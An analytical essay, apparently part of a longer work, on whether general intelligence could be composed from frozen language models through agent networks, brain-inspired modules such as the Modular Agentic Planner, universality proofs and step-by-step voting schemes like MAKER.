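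Excluding workarounds altogether would be too strict, because people also make up for weak memory, for example by keeping a diary. The memory tests in *A Definition of AGI* concern behaviour, such as recalling the gist of a story or continuing to follow a user's correction without a reminder, so a scaffold that took good notes could in principle pass some of them. If it passed all of them as reliably as a person, it would be hard to say what the system still lacked. The warning against workarounds is more convincing as a prediction that they will fail when the tests become longer and more varied.

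Hendrycks and colleagues don't object to a system having separate parts. They suggest that long-term memory might itself be a small add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. But adjusting weights is training, so a ban on all training would forbid such a module.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues for the patchwork hypothesis, which is that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. Today's agents have uneven skills, and their scaffolds and tools make them more uneven. In a network, an agent could pass each task to whichever agent had the most skill or the right tools. If no agent could do the task alone, they could split it up or work on it together.

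Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. An orchestrator, Agent A, has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. They conclude that the system can do financial analysis although no single agent in it can.

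The example explains delegation well, but it isn't strong evidence for the hypothesis. Agents B and D differ because one has a search tool and the other can run code, so they could be two instances of the same model. A single instance with both tools and a document reader might do all four jobs in turn. If so, the report needs several agents only because somebody divided the tools among them.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that the best model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialist models, and shared communication standards will let these specialists find and use one another. The network might become general slowly, as skills accumulated, or suddenly, when somebody introduced a better orchestrator. It might not need an orchestrator, because agents could buy skills from each other. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. No experiment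 supports this forecast. It also assumes that the market keeps producing newly fine-tuned specialists, but after a ban on all training the network would be limited to those already on sale.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea that a group can be an agent. A group such as a corporation may have beliefs and aims that differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to open a factory only if it would be both safe and profitable. Ann thinks it would be both, Ben thinks it would be safe but unprofitable, and Cem thinks it would be profitable but unsafe. If they vote on each question separately, a majority of two to one says the factory would be safe, and the same majority says it would be profitable. The company therefore opens the factory, although two of its three directors believe it should not.

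A company can also do things that none of its employees could do alone, such as designing an airliner. But its employees are already generally intelligent, able to learn an unfamiliar job or notice that an instruction makes no sense. The company is therefore evidence that organisation extends general intelligence, but much weaker evidence that organisation can create it from parts that lack it. A brain is a better example of this, since no single neuron is intelligent. But its neurons developed and learned together, whereas frozen models cannot adapt to each other when they are combined.

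Groups of AI agents would have some advantages over companies. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange information very quickly, may be copies of one model, and could each deal directly with a coordinator, without layers of managers. These advantages would make a group faster and easier to run, but they would not give it an ability that every copy lacked.

### Recognising a composed AGI

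A network of agents may become a general intelligence at no clear moment, whereas a single new model has a release date and people can test it. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. They do not specify how many domains are enough. They would also track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new capabilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form.

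A router over a thousand narrow tools fails the requirement that no member can solve the task alone. The router is a program that reads each request and forwards it to a specialist, such as a translator, a tax calculator or a chess engine. Every task it completes is one that some tool could have completed alone. This would still be true with a million tools that together covered everything people routinely do with their minds. Yet a system with that range would come very close to meeting the definition of AGI that Tomašev and colleagues use, and their own account of a patchwork includes sending each task to the most skilled agent. It would be better to require that the network cover the whole range of tasks and that no member do so alone.

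A real router with a thousand tools would fall far short of that range, though a badly chosen exam might not show it. Legg and Hutter raised this concern in 2007 with the example of a computer that had separate algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ score and be "next to useless" at anything else. An examiner could expose such a system by setting tasks for which it had no tool. On Chollet's definition, it would get no credit even for the tasks it passed, because its builder had supplied all of its skills.

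The result also depends on what a member may use when it works alone. If the network is compared with a bare language model, adding a calculator may be enough to let it solve tasks that the model can't. The test is much harder to pass if the lone model gets the same tools and as much computation as the network. A network might even fail because one of its members was already an AGI and could do every task alone. The comparison therefore helps to show where generality comes from, but whether the network is general at all depends on the breadth of tasks it can do.

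If a system can hire humans for the steps it cannot do, a very simple program could reach the standard of a well-educated adult by paying one and forwarding every request. Tomašev and colleagues concede that human participation arguably trivialises the idea, but they would still accept a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if people did only narrow, specialised or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. Paying a courier to deliver a parcel would not disqualify a system by that standard, or by that of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition leaves out physical abilities. Paying a lawyer to decide whether an argument holds up is different, even if the task is narrow, because the lawyer supplies some of the reasoning that the system is meant to have.

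Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty with their human comparison group. If the experts in that group could use any technology, they could match a superintelligence by first building one, so they are limited to the technology of 2010. The corresponding precaution for a composed system is to test it with no people available to help. If its performance collapses, it was relying on people for more than minor tasks.

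### The designers' share of the credit

Even a system with no human workers contains a lot of human thought. A builder who knows the tasks in advance can write a prompt for each type, choose suitable tools and add a rule for every mistake. The Anthropic engineer whose agents wrote applications revised his evaluator's prompt several times because the evaluator kept approving faulty work. Each revision put some of his judgement into the scaffold. If a team does this for every task on a benchmark, a high score partly measures the team's ability to handle many kinds of task.

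The usual remedy is to fix a general scaffold before the test. The builder hands over the weights, prompts, tools and routing rules, and somebody else chooses tasks the builder has not seen. No person may change the system or help it until the test is over, but the system may write itself new tools, since those are its own work. To keep the tasks unpredictable, an examiner could adapt a proposal from *Universal Intelligence* and generate the environments with random programs. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or substituting similar ones to catch systems trained on the test.

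The planner, worker and checker that priced the school coaches would be eligible for such a test, because nothing in their scaffold was specific to transport. The same three prompts could be used to plan a hospital rota. The engineer's system is more specialised, because its evaluator opens a program in a browser and clicks through it. To review a contract, the system would need a different evaluator, which either the engineer would have to supply beforehand or the system would have to build itself.

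A system can count as generally intelligent even if people designed a general scaffold that determines how it plans and checks its work. Developers also choose what a single model learns from, and evolution shaped the human brain, so if earlier design disqualified a system, nothing would qualify, including people. Keeping the scaffold fixed only rules out help aimed at the particular tasks in the test. A high score from a scaffold that its builders tuned on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of AGI, while a lower score on unseen tasks may be better evidence of generality.

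## Modules that stand in for brain areas

A general scaffold needs some way to divide up the work, and the human brain is an obvious model because everybody accepts it as generally intelligent. A forum commenter proposed copying it literally. An instance named "amygdala" would rate the current level of fear from 0 to 100, a "hippocampus" would store and retrieve memories, and the cortex would handle abstract queries. The commenter had drawn up the diagram of structures and roles with ChatGPT in a few minutes.

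Researchers who build such systems usually copy the brain's functions more than its anatomy. They look for jobs that a mind has to do and a language model does badly, and give each one to a module.

### Modules in brains and in older programs

In neuroscience, a module is a part of the brain that does a specific job which other parts cannot easily take over. Much of the evidence for modules comes from brain injuries. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a paper in favour of giving AI agents an "Artificial Prefrontal Cortex", describes patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. They speak fluently and still know what words mean, but they fail at tasks that take several planned steps. Some people with severe damage to their language areas can hardly speak but can still do sums or play chess. Neuroscientists infer from such cases that language and planning depend on at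 least partly separate areas. The separation is not complete, since most areas take part in many tasks.

*Beyond Scaling* compares language models to patients with prefrontal damage, because the models know an enormous amount but are "planning-fragile" when many actions build on one another. The comparison describes a symptom but doesn't establish whether a separate planning module or more training of the same network would fix it.

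AI researchers were building modular programs, called cognitive architectures, long before there were language models. Each has a fixed set of parts, such as a memory and a decision procedure, that work together roughly as the parts of a human mind do. Many run on rules, each with a condition and an action. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a 1972 book by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in which a thermostat turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off.

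Soar, one of the best-known cognitive architectures, keeps its rules in long-term memory and a description of the current situation in working memory. In each cycle, the rules whose conditions match the situation propose and rank possible actions. Soar picks the best one, and further rules carry it out. If no action is valid or several tie, it creates a subgoal to resolve the problem. It has separate stores for facts and for past events, and it can write new rules for itself.

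ACT-R, another long-running architecture, has modules for vision, movement, goals and memory retrieval. Each module makes only a small result available to the rest of the system, and a central rule matcher reads these results and applies one rule at a time. Researchers have linked the modules to brain regions, and the rule matcher to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions.

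The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness, but it also works as a design for combining models. In the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete for a small shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winner's content to all the others, so they can work on the same problem. A builder could imitate this with a short shared page of text. In each round, every model instance reads the page and proposes an entry, and a selector picks one to put on the page. The design makes most sense when the specialists have different knowledge, because copies of one model with different prompts may have little information to exchange.

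According to Sumers and colleagues, cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI partly because they only worked in domains that could be described in formal logic, and partly because people had to write so many rules in advance. A language model eases both problems because it accepts any text and has learned from the internet which continuations are plausible. Sumers and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic version of a rule system, since a classical rule turns a string of symbols into one specific other string, whereas a prompt can have many continuations. The drawback is that engineers can't read a model's weights the way they can read Soar's rules.

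Their framework, CoALA, describes a language agent by its memory, its possible actions and its decision procedure. Memory is either working or long-term. Actions are internal, such as retrieving a memory, or external, such as opening a web page. The decision procedure is a loop in which the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it. In these terms, the system that priced the school coaches had a working memory (the scaffold's notes) and an evaluation step (the checker). It had no long-term memory, so it could not learn from this year's mistake when pricing next year's trip.

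CoALA helps identify what an agent lacks, but it is weak evidence for premise 3 because its vocabulary can describe bad agents as well as it describes good ones. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) objects that CoALA covers a single agent and leaves collaboration open. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) write that CoALA leaves open how to build the agents.

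Liu and colleagues want builders to base their designs on established models of human thinking or on known algorithms, because there are too many possible arrangements to try them all. One of their examples is an agent that recommends what to say in a delicate situation. It follows a theory in which speakers choose their words by imagining how listeners will react. One module collects advice, another drafts possible remarks, a third describes the audience, a fourth simulates the audience's reactions, and a fifth chooses the best remark. Each module takes in text and returns text. Human judges preferred the agent's suggestions to those of simpler versions.

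### Herd's argument from missing functions

Herd, who made the 2023 forecast about "agentized" models discussed earlier, had spent about 20 years studying how the brain produces executive function, the processes people use to direct their own thinking. He thought a language model by itself was like a person with excellent automatic language but no goals, executive function, memory of past events or senses. In an ordinary chat, the user supplies the executive function by choosing a goal, judging the answer and trying another prompt if the answer isn't good enough.

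Herd then argued that software can take over these jobs. AutoGPT already had simple versions of planning and memory, and it used the model to check whether each subgoal was complete. HuggingGPT, a system in which ChatGPT picks other AI models from an online library and runs them, could interpret images and sound. In ACT-R's terms, Herd was replacing the rule matcher with a language model and arranging the other modules around it.

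| Function | Brain area usually associated with it | Counterpart in a composed system |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prefrontal cortex | An instance with instructions to split a goal into steps |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex and areas connected to it | The context window, which the scaffold fills before each call |
| Episodic memory | Hippocampus and nearby areas | A store of past text that the scaffold searches |
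| Error monitoring | Anterior cingulate cortex | An instance that checks a proposed step and objects if it is wrong |
| Action selection | Basal ganglia | An instance that names the next step, or code that compares scores for several candidates |

He then argued that the functions reinforce one another. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. A call that acts as executive function identifies which part of the task went wrong. If the agent found a hairbrush but couldn't complete the order, the scaffold retrieves memories of ordering from similar websites. If it never found one, the scaffold retrieves memories in which a hairbrush appeared under another name. The diagnosis helps the search find the right memories, which the agent needs to make use of the diagnosis. Retrieving only relevant memories also keeps irrelevant text out of the context window, which helps every later call.

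In a later comment, Herd guessed that some fairly obvious work on episodic memory and executive function would lead to AGI that used perhaps ten times as many model calls as plain prompting, depending on the problem. He thought roughly human-level systems were quite achievable, but that progress beyond that level might be much slower because the models had learned from the products of human intelligence.

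He guessed the factor of ten without measuring it. He was more cautious in the original argument, where he called much of it speculative and thought it unlikely that adding these functions to the models of 2023 would be enough to produce an AI that could end humanity. One part of his diagnosis, that a model has to make each decision in one pass and cannot stop to think, is now out of date because reasoning models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. His claim that the modules reinforce each other has held up better, and it can be tested. It predicts that the gain from using two modules together, *g*(A, B), is larger than the sum of their separate gains, *g*(A) + *g*(B).

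### The Modular Agentic Planner

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes a planner built from six GPT-4 instances with different prompts. The idea came from the finding that models looking for a route through a building described in text often moved between unconnected rooms, although they could tell that such a move was impossible when asked about it separately. In a talk at Microsoft, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Momennejad generalises from this that models can often carry out each part of planning in isolation but struggle to coordinate the parts.

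The planner, called MAP, is easiest to follow on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues disguised it as a puzzle about lists of numbers so that GPT-4 could not rely on solutions it had seen in training. Suppose list A contains 0, 1 and 2, lists B and C are empty, and the goal is to move all three numbers to C in the same order. Only the last number in a list can move, and only to an empty list or one whose numbers are all smaller.

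1. The TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal. Here it would be to get 1 and 2 into list B, so that 0 is free to move.
2. The Actor proposes two moves, such as 2 to B and 2 to C.
3. The Monitor checks them against the rules. If the Actor had proposed moving 1, the Monitor would have objected that 2 was in the way, and the Actor would have tried again.
4. The Predictor writes out the position that each move would produce.
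5. The Actor, Monitor and Predictor repeat their work from both new positions, and the Evaluator estimates how far each of the four results is from the intermediate goal. If the first move was 2 to C, the best result is one move away. If it was 2 to B, the best is two moves away. The scaffold therefore chooses C.
6. The Orchestrator decides whether the planner has reached the intermediate goal. If not, the loop starts again from the Actor. Once it has, the planner turns to the final goal.

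MAP makes no real move until the plan is complete, so one wrong prediction could spoil everything after it.

Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex, and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the anterior prefrontal cortex. They name no counterpart for the Actor. The match is loose, since two of the three regions are each paired with two modules. They say they added the Monitor because language models tend to break rules, and the Orchestrator because the planner needed a way to determine when to stop. Several of the other modules resemble standard parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

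*Nature Communications* published a version of the work in 2025. The preprint gives these average percentages of problems solved:

| Task | GPT-4, plain request | Best competing method | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 3 disks | 11 | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, 4 disks | 2 | 5 | 24 |
| Shortest route of 4 steps | 20 | 50 | 95 |
| Route to the larger reward | 54 | 91 | 100 |
| The same after a door closes | 54 | 69 | 85 |
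| The same after the rewards change | 31 | 54 | 48 |
| Delivering goods by lorry and plane | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Stacking blocks, with misleading names | 0.2 | 10.6 | 27.4 |

The competing methods were GPT-4 with a few worked examples, GPT-4 reasoning step by step, a debate between several instances without special roles, and tree of thoughts, which searches through possible next steps as MAP does but has fewer kinds of module. MAP lost to the best of them only after the rewards changed, and the six-point gap was less than one problem on that 13-problem test. On the Tower of Hanoi, MAP never proposed an illegal move, while a single GPT-4 made illegal moves 12% to 30% of the time on the three-disk puzzle.

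The comparison on the three-disk puzzle somewhat overstates MAP's advantage, because Mondal and colleagues had given the TaskDecomposer a description of a good strategy. When they gave GPT-4 the same description and had it reason step by step, it solved 50%, 24 points fewer than MAP. MAP also needed about 43 calls and 50,000 tokens of input for a puzzle that takes 4.4 moves on average. That is far beyond Herd's factor of ten, and a fair test would give a single instance as much computation. Momennejad herself calls these "toy research tasks".

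MAP's builders also chose the modules for each task. The route problems used no Predictor or TaskDecomposer, and the delivery and block problems used no search because it cost too much. Only the Tower of Hanoi tested the full design. A better sign of generality is that MAP still did slightly better than GPT-4 when the worked examples came from a different puzzle. With examples from the Tower of Hanoi, MAP solved only 6.6% of the block problems, and GPT-4 solved none.

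MAP could partly make up for a weaker model. With the smaller Llama3-70B in every module, it solved half of the three-disk problems, compared with 29% for the best method that used Llama3-70B alone. GPT-4 also solved half when it was given the strategy and reasoned step by step. This is probably the study's most encouraging result for anyone limited to frozen models, though the test had only 24 problems.

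### What removing a module shows

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. This resembles studying brain injuries, but researchers can choose exactly what to remove and repeat the test as often as they like. On the three-disk puzzle, MAP's score fell from 74% to 50% without the TaskDecomposer, to 32% without the search and to 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of MAP's moves were illegal, so the other modules did not make up for its absence.

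The three losses of 24, 42 and 47 points add up to 113, more than MAP's full score of 74, so the modules' contributions overlap and the score can't be divided among them. Without its search or its Monitor, MAP did worse than GPT-4 with two worked examples, which needs only one call. These modules help mainly in combination, which fits Herd's claim about reinforcement, though a proper test would also need the score of each module alone.

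*BrainMem* (2026) has a similar gap. It added working, episodic and semantic memory modules to GPT-4o one at a time, and reports that success on simulated household tasks rose from 64% to 76%. Because it tested only one order, the result can't show whether episodic memory helps more when working memory is already there.

An ablation also can't show that a job needs its own instance of a model. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can check without error whether a move in the Tower of Hanoi is legal. An ablation doesn't support the comparison with the brain in particular, either. *M-Plan* (2026), a planner built on Qwen3-32B, has modules called Optimizer, Insighter and Hinter, which correspond to no brain area. Removing modules makes that system worse too, and the loss is severe without the Hinter, which steers the planner away from dead ends.

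Results from 2023 are also weak evidence of what modules add to today's models. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of MAP with a reasoning model. The nearest test is in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), whose planner has some agents with fixed roles and others that it creates as needed. On Tower of Hanoi problems of increasing size, the planner succeeded 91% of the time, against 73% for GPT-5-mini alone. GPT-5-mini is a small reasoning model and had no modules, yet GPT-4 had failed nearly nine times out of ten on the puzzle's simplest form. Training supplied much of the planning ability that Mondal and colleagues had to build with modules, although the two tests differ in wording and difficulty.

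Modules may still be useful, because both systems eliminated a similar share of the failures that remained with a plain request to the same model. MAP gained 63 of the 89 points that GPT-4 was missing, or about 71%, and the later system gained 18 of 27, or 67%. Part of the later gain may come from PDDL itself, a formal language for describing planning problems that ordinary planning software can read.

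### Chang's coordination layer

In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) claims that language models already contain the patterns AGI needs, and that the main thing missing is control over how a system uses them. If he is right, builders could make great progress with frozen models. He proposes a coordination layer with four levels and relates each level to a function of the prefrontal cortex.

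The lowest level, semantic anchoring, selects the right patterns by putting suitable examples and instructions in the prompt, much as the prefrontal cortex broadcasts a goal. The second checks whether the written reasoning supports the answer, just as executive function filters out bad candidates. The third, which Chang compares to working memory, stores commitments and the reasons for them so that the system can undo a mistake without starting again. The fourth coordinates several agents and decides when to give an answer, revise it or refuse, as people do when they judge how sure they are.

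He gives a formula for the lowest level:

*S* = ρ − *d* − γ log *k*

Here ρ is how strongly the prompt supports a pattern, *d* is how much the output varies when the prompt changes slightly, *k* is the number of examples or other cues, and γ sets the penalty for adding more. The model follows whichever pattern has the highest score, either the one the prompt calls for or its usual habit. With too few examples the model follows its habit, and with too many the penalty outweighs what they add. Chang showed models the false equations 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. When he then asked for 8 − 3, every frontier model he tested answered 11 instead of 5.

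The demonstration shows how much two lines of text can change a model's output. But it used only a model and a prompt, with no coordination layer, and the model inferred without one that the minus sign now meant plus. If anything, the result suggests that models already do some of this coordination.

Chang denies that reasoning models supply the missing layer. He argues that training on long chains of reasoning produces a fluent imitation of deliberation, and that the faults get worse as models improve. He reports that sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, rose across the GPT-5 line and reached 11.4% for GPT-5.1. This is a good reason to want an outside check on a model's conclusions, but it is weak evidence that trained reasoning adds no real control, since a model can give in too easily to users and still plan well. His own experiments cover causal judgements and sycophancy,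 which is a narrow basis for a claim about the main obstacle to AGI.

### Instances and brain areas

MAP's modules were specialized for their jobs only by their prompts and a few examples, whereas the areas of a brain develop together. Mondal and colleagues suspect that this limits the planner. They suggest jointly training smaller models to act as its modules, which a ban on all training would rule out.

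Brain areas also exchange far more information than modules do. About 200 million nerve fibres constantly carry signals in both directions between the two halves of a human brain, while a module sends a few lines of text and waits. Herd thought that natural language would be enough for much cognitive work, and he is clearly right about the Tower of Hanoi, because one short line describes the whole position. Language is less likely to be enough for judging whether a bridge looks safe to cross, because a written description may leave out an important crack.

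Specialised brain areas differ physically, but MAP's six modules are all the same network, GPT-4. The Monitor could catch the Actor's illegal moves because GPT-4 could recognise such moves when that was its only task. The design gave less protection when GPT-4 judged badly, whether proposing moves or assessing them. In a run with six failures, Mondal and colleagues found that the Actor sometimes proposed no move that made progress, and that the Evaluator sometimes passed over a good one.

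A module can also share a name with a brain area or function without sharing its mechanism. In neuroscience, conflict monitoring usually means detecting that two responses are competing, as when a person has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. MAP's Monitor instead compares a move with written rules. The "amygdala" that returns a number from 0 to 100 is even less like the real one, which can raise the heart rate, redirect attention and strengthen a memory at the same time.

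Supporters can answer that only function matters. If the Monitor stops illegal moves, it makes no difference how the anterior cingulate cortex would have done it. This is a good answer, and it agrees with definitions of intelligence that judge a system by its performance. But it makes the brain much weaker evidence for the design, because the brain is evidence that particular areas, with particular computations and connections, can produce general intelligence together. A system that shares only a list of functions with the brain needs evidence of its own. The list might also be incomplete, since it contains only the functions that psychologists have identified.

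The same answer counts against Chang's dismissal of reasoning models. If a prompted checker counts as real monitoring because it performs that function, then so does a model that catches its own mistakes partway through a long response. Liu and colleagues can accept this, since they treat a reasoning model as a design with one module.

A system can have a module for a function and still perform that function badly. *PRISM* (2026) tested agents with separate memory and planning modules on tasks in simulated environments. With GPT-5.2 in both modules, the agent succeeded 74% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of them, it succeeded 72% or 70% of the time, depending on which module was replaced, so combining the two models brought no improvement. Humans succeeded 92% of the time and failed mostly because they misjudged how close they had to be to an object to use it. The agents failed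 because they put subgoals in the wrong order or headed for places that did not exist.

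## What a chain of calls can compute, and how long it can run without error

A single bad step, such as heading for a place that does not exist, may make an agent fail its whole task. Premise 4 requires builders to keep such mistakes very rare or catch them in time. A more basic question is whether a frozen model with a limited context window could carry out every computation an ordinary computer can, given unlimited calls and no mistakes.

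### Adding a memory to a fixed window

A model is deterministic if it always returns the same output for the same text. A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks among likely tokens, and builders can aim for determinism by setting it to zero. Suppose a deterministic model knew only two tokens, 0 and 1, and had a window of three tokens. It could receive only eight full inputs, from 000 to 111, so a table with eight lines could replace it. The table for a real model would be far too long to write out, but it would still be finite. Computer scientists call a machine with a fixed number of possible states a finite automaton.

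A finite automaton cannot do some simple tasks for inputs of every length. For example, checking whether a string of brackets balances requires counting how many are still open, and in a long enough string that count can exceed the highest number the automaton can track. Strictly speaking, a laptop is a finite automaton too, because its memory is finite, but its owner can add another disk without redesigning the processor.

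Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that a language model connected to a memory that can grow without limit can simulate a universal Turing machine. He used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and did not change the weights.

A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, the table specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it on the tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists widely accept but cannot prove, such a machine can carry out every step-by-step procedure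 that any computer could follow.

Schuurmans chose a universal machine with 15 states, labelled A to O, and two symbols, 0 and 1. He wrote one prompt for each state and stored the prompts in the memory along with the contents of the tape. One memory entry holds the current prompt and another holds the position of the head. Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is at cell 42, which contains a 1. One cycle then goes like this:

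1. The scaffold fetches the current prompt and inserts the symbol from cell 42. After some worked examples, the prompt says, in a terse code, that the result is "write 0, move right, go to B", but that if 1 equals 1 the result is "write 1, move right, stay in A".
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. Since 1 does equal 1, the model should return the second result. If the cell had contained a 0, the condition would have been "if 0 equals 1", and the model should have returned the first.
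3. A simple pattern matcher finds the assignments in the model's output.
4. The scaffold writes 1 in cell 42, changes the head's position to 43 and stores the prompt for state A as the next one to use. The cycle repeats until the next prompt is the word "halt".

The model only works out whether a condition holds and copies out the matching text. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans tried all 29 and got the right output each time. Because the model was deterministic, those 29 checks cover computations of any length. He also kept the pattern matcher too weak to be universal by itself, so that the universality could not come from the scaffold alone.

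The construction did not work with every model Schuurmans considered. Even the one he used could not reliably follow an "if … then … else" instruction, so he had to rewrite every rule as a plain "if … then".

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) considered the pattern matcher a weakness of the earlier proof and removed it in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. In their version, the model reads a window at the front of a long string and adds its output to the end, then the window moves forward one symbol. This is almost exactly a Lag system, a kind of machine that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. The string serves as memory because whatever the model adds eventually reaches the window. They converted the 15-state machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly.

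The paper calls the model "unaided", but something outside the model has to store the unlimited string and move the window. Each new token goes at the far end of that string, whereas normal text generation puts it directly after the text the model has just read. The method is also very slow. The number of calls needed to move the simulated head one cell to the right grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string ten times as long needs about a thousand times as many calls.

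### Why universality is not intelligence

These proofs refute the objection that a frozen model's fixed window permanently limits what a system built on it can compute. They are weak evidence for anything more, because very simple systems can also carry out any computation. One is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which an eight-line table sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. It needs an endless repeating pattern to start from, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. Schuurmans used Rule 110 in earlier versions of his proof. In the final version, a table with 29 entries could do everything the model does.

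A universal machine also needs a program. If some computer program would amount to AGI, a home computer from the 1980s could run it, given enough disks and an enormous amount of time. The owners of those computers did not have AGI, because they did not know how to write that program. The builder of a composed system has the same problem. Its program is the prompts and scaffold, and proving that a suitable program could run does not help anyone write it.

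Most scaffolds are written in ordinary programming languages, which are universal without any model. Builders add a language model because it can respond sensibly to requests that nobody has reduced to exact rules. Those requests don't come from a list of 29 prompts that builders can check in advance, so some calls will go wrong.

### How errors compound

Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The chance of completing *s* steps correctly is then 0.99 to the power *s*. It falls below one half at the 69th step, and is 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. At 99.9% per step, the chance stays above one half until the 693rd step. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point.

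Doing everything in one long call does not avoid the problem, because the model's early mistakes stay in the context. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's success on a combined task differs significantly from what its success on the separate parts would predict. It also cites research that attributes part of the decline to models being influenced by their own earlier mistakes. The multiplication above may therefore be too optimistic for a single long call.

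It underestimates the chance of success when mistakes can be repaired. People make errors on nearly every long project and still finish, because they notice and fix most of them. The checker in the school-coach example had the same purpose. But a checker has to be very good to make a long chain reliable. If each step has a 1% error rate and the checker catches nine errors in ten, a project of 10,000 steps has about one chance in 22,000 of containing no undetected error. If the checker catches 99 in 100, the chance is 37%. To improve on that, the builders need a better checker or a task that can succeed despite some mistakes.

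### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested how many steps a chain of calls could run without an error. Most of them work at the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1).

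The Modular Agentic Planner had to work out its own plan for this puzzle, but MAKER's prompts contained one. The plan was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. With two disks on the first peg, this puts the small disk on the second peg, the large disk on the third, and then the small disk on top of the large one. The rule works for any even number of disks, and a person could follow it without understanding why it works.

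Even so, language models struggle to follow a known plan for long enough. Apple researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, on the puzzle. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the models solved small versions perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves. Pushkin and Abbé note that stating the strategy in the prompt helped little.

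MAKER makes a separate call for every move. Each call gives a model instance the rule, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The instance returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold copies into the next request. No request includes the history of the game, so the context stays short however long the game lasts.

The scaffold also makes several calls for the same move and counts identical answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. With *k* = 3, an answer can win by three votes to none or by four to one. Let *p* be the chance that a single call is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong calls agree with one another. The chance that the right answer wins is

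*p*^k / (*p*^k + (1 − *p*)^k)

With *k* = 3, one series of votes in which the right answer wins is right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). The opposite series, in which the wrong answer wins, has probability (1 − *p*)⁴*p*. The first is therefore (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. So the odds in favour of the right answer are the odds that a single vote is right, raised to the power of *k*.

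When *p* is 0.99, the odds that a single vote is right are 99 to 1. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is the chance of a right decision raised to the power of 1,048,575.

| Lead required (*k*) | Odds of a right decision on one move | Chance of no error in the whole puzzle | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | Practically zero | 2.04 |
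| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | About 96 million to 1 | 99% | 4.08 |

With *k* = 3, the scaffold makes about one wrong decision in every 970,000, and the puzzle requires slightly more decisions than that. Increasing the required lead by one vote nearly removes the risk. For a fixed chance of success, each vote added to the lead allows a chain about 99 times as long, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

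This efficiency depends on small steps. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, it would get all of them right about 0.004% of the time, and matching answers would take a very long time to appear. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, solving the puzzle would then be more than 10,000 times as expensive.

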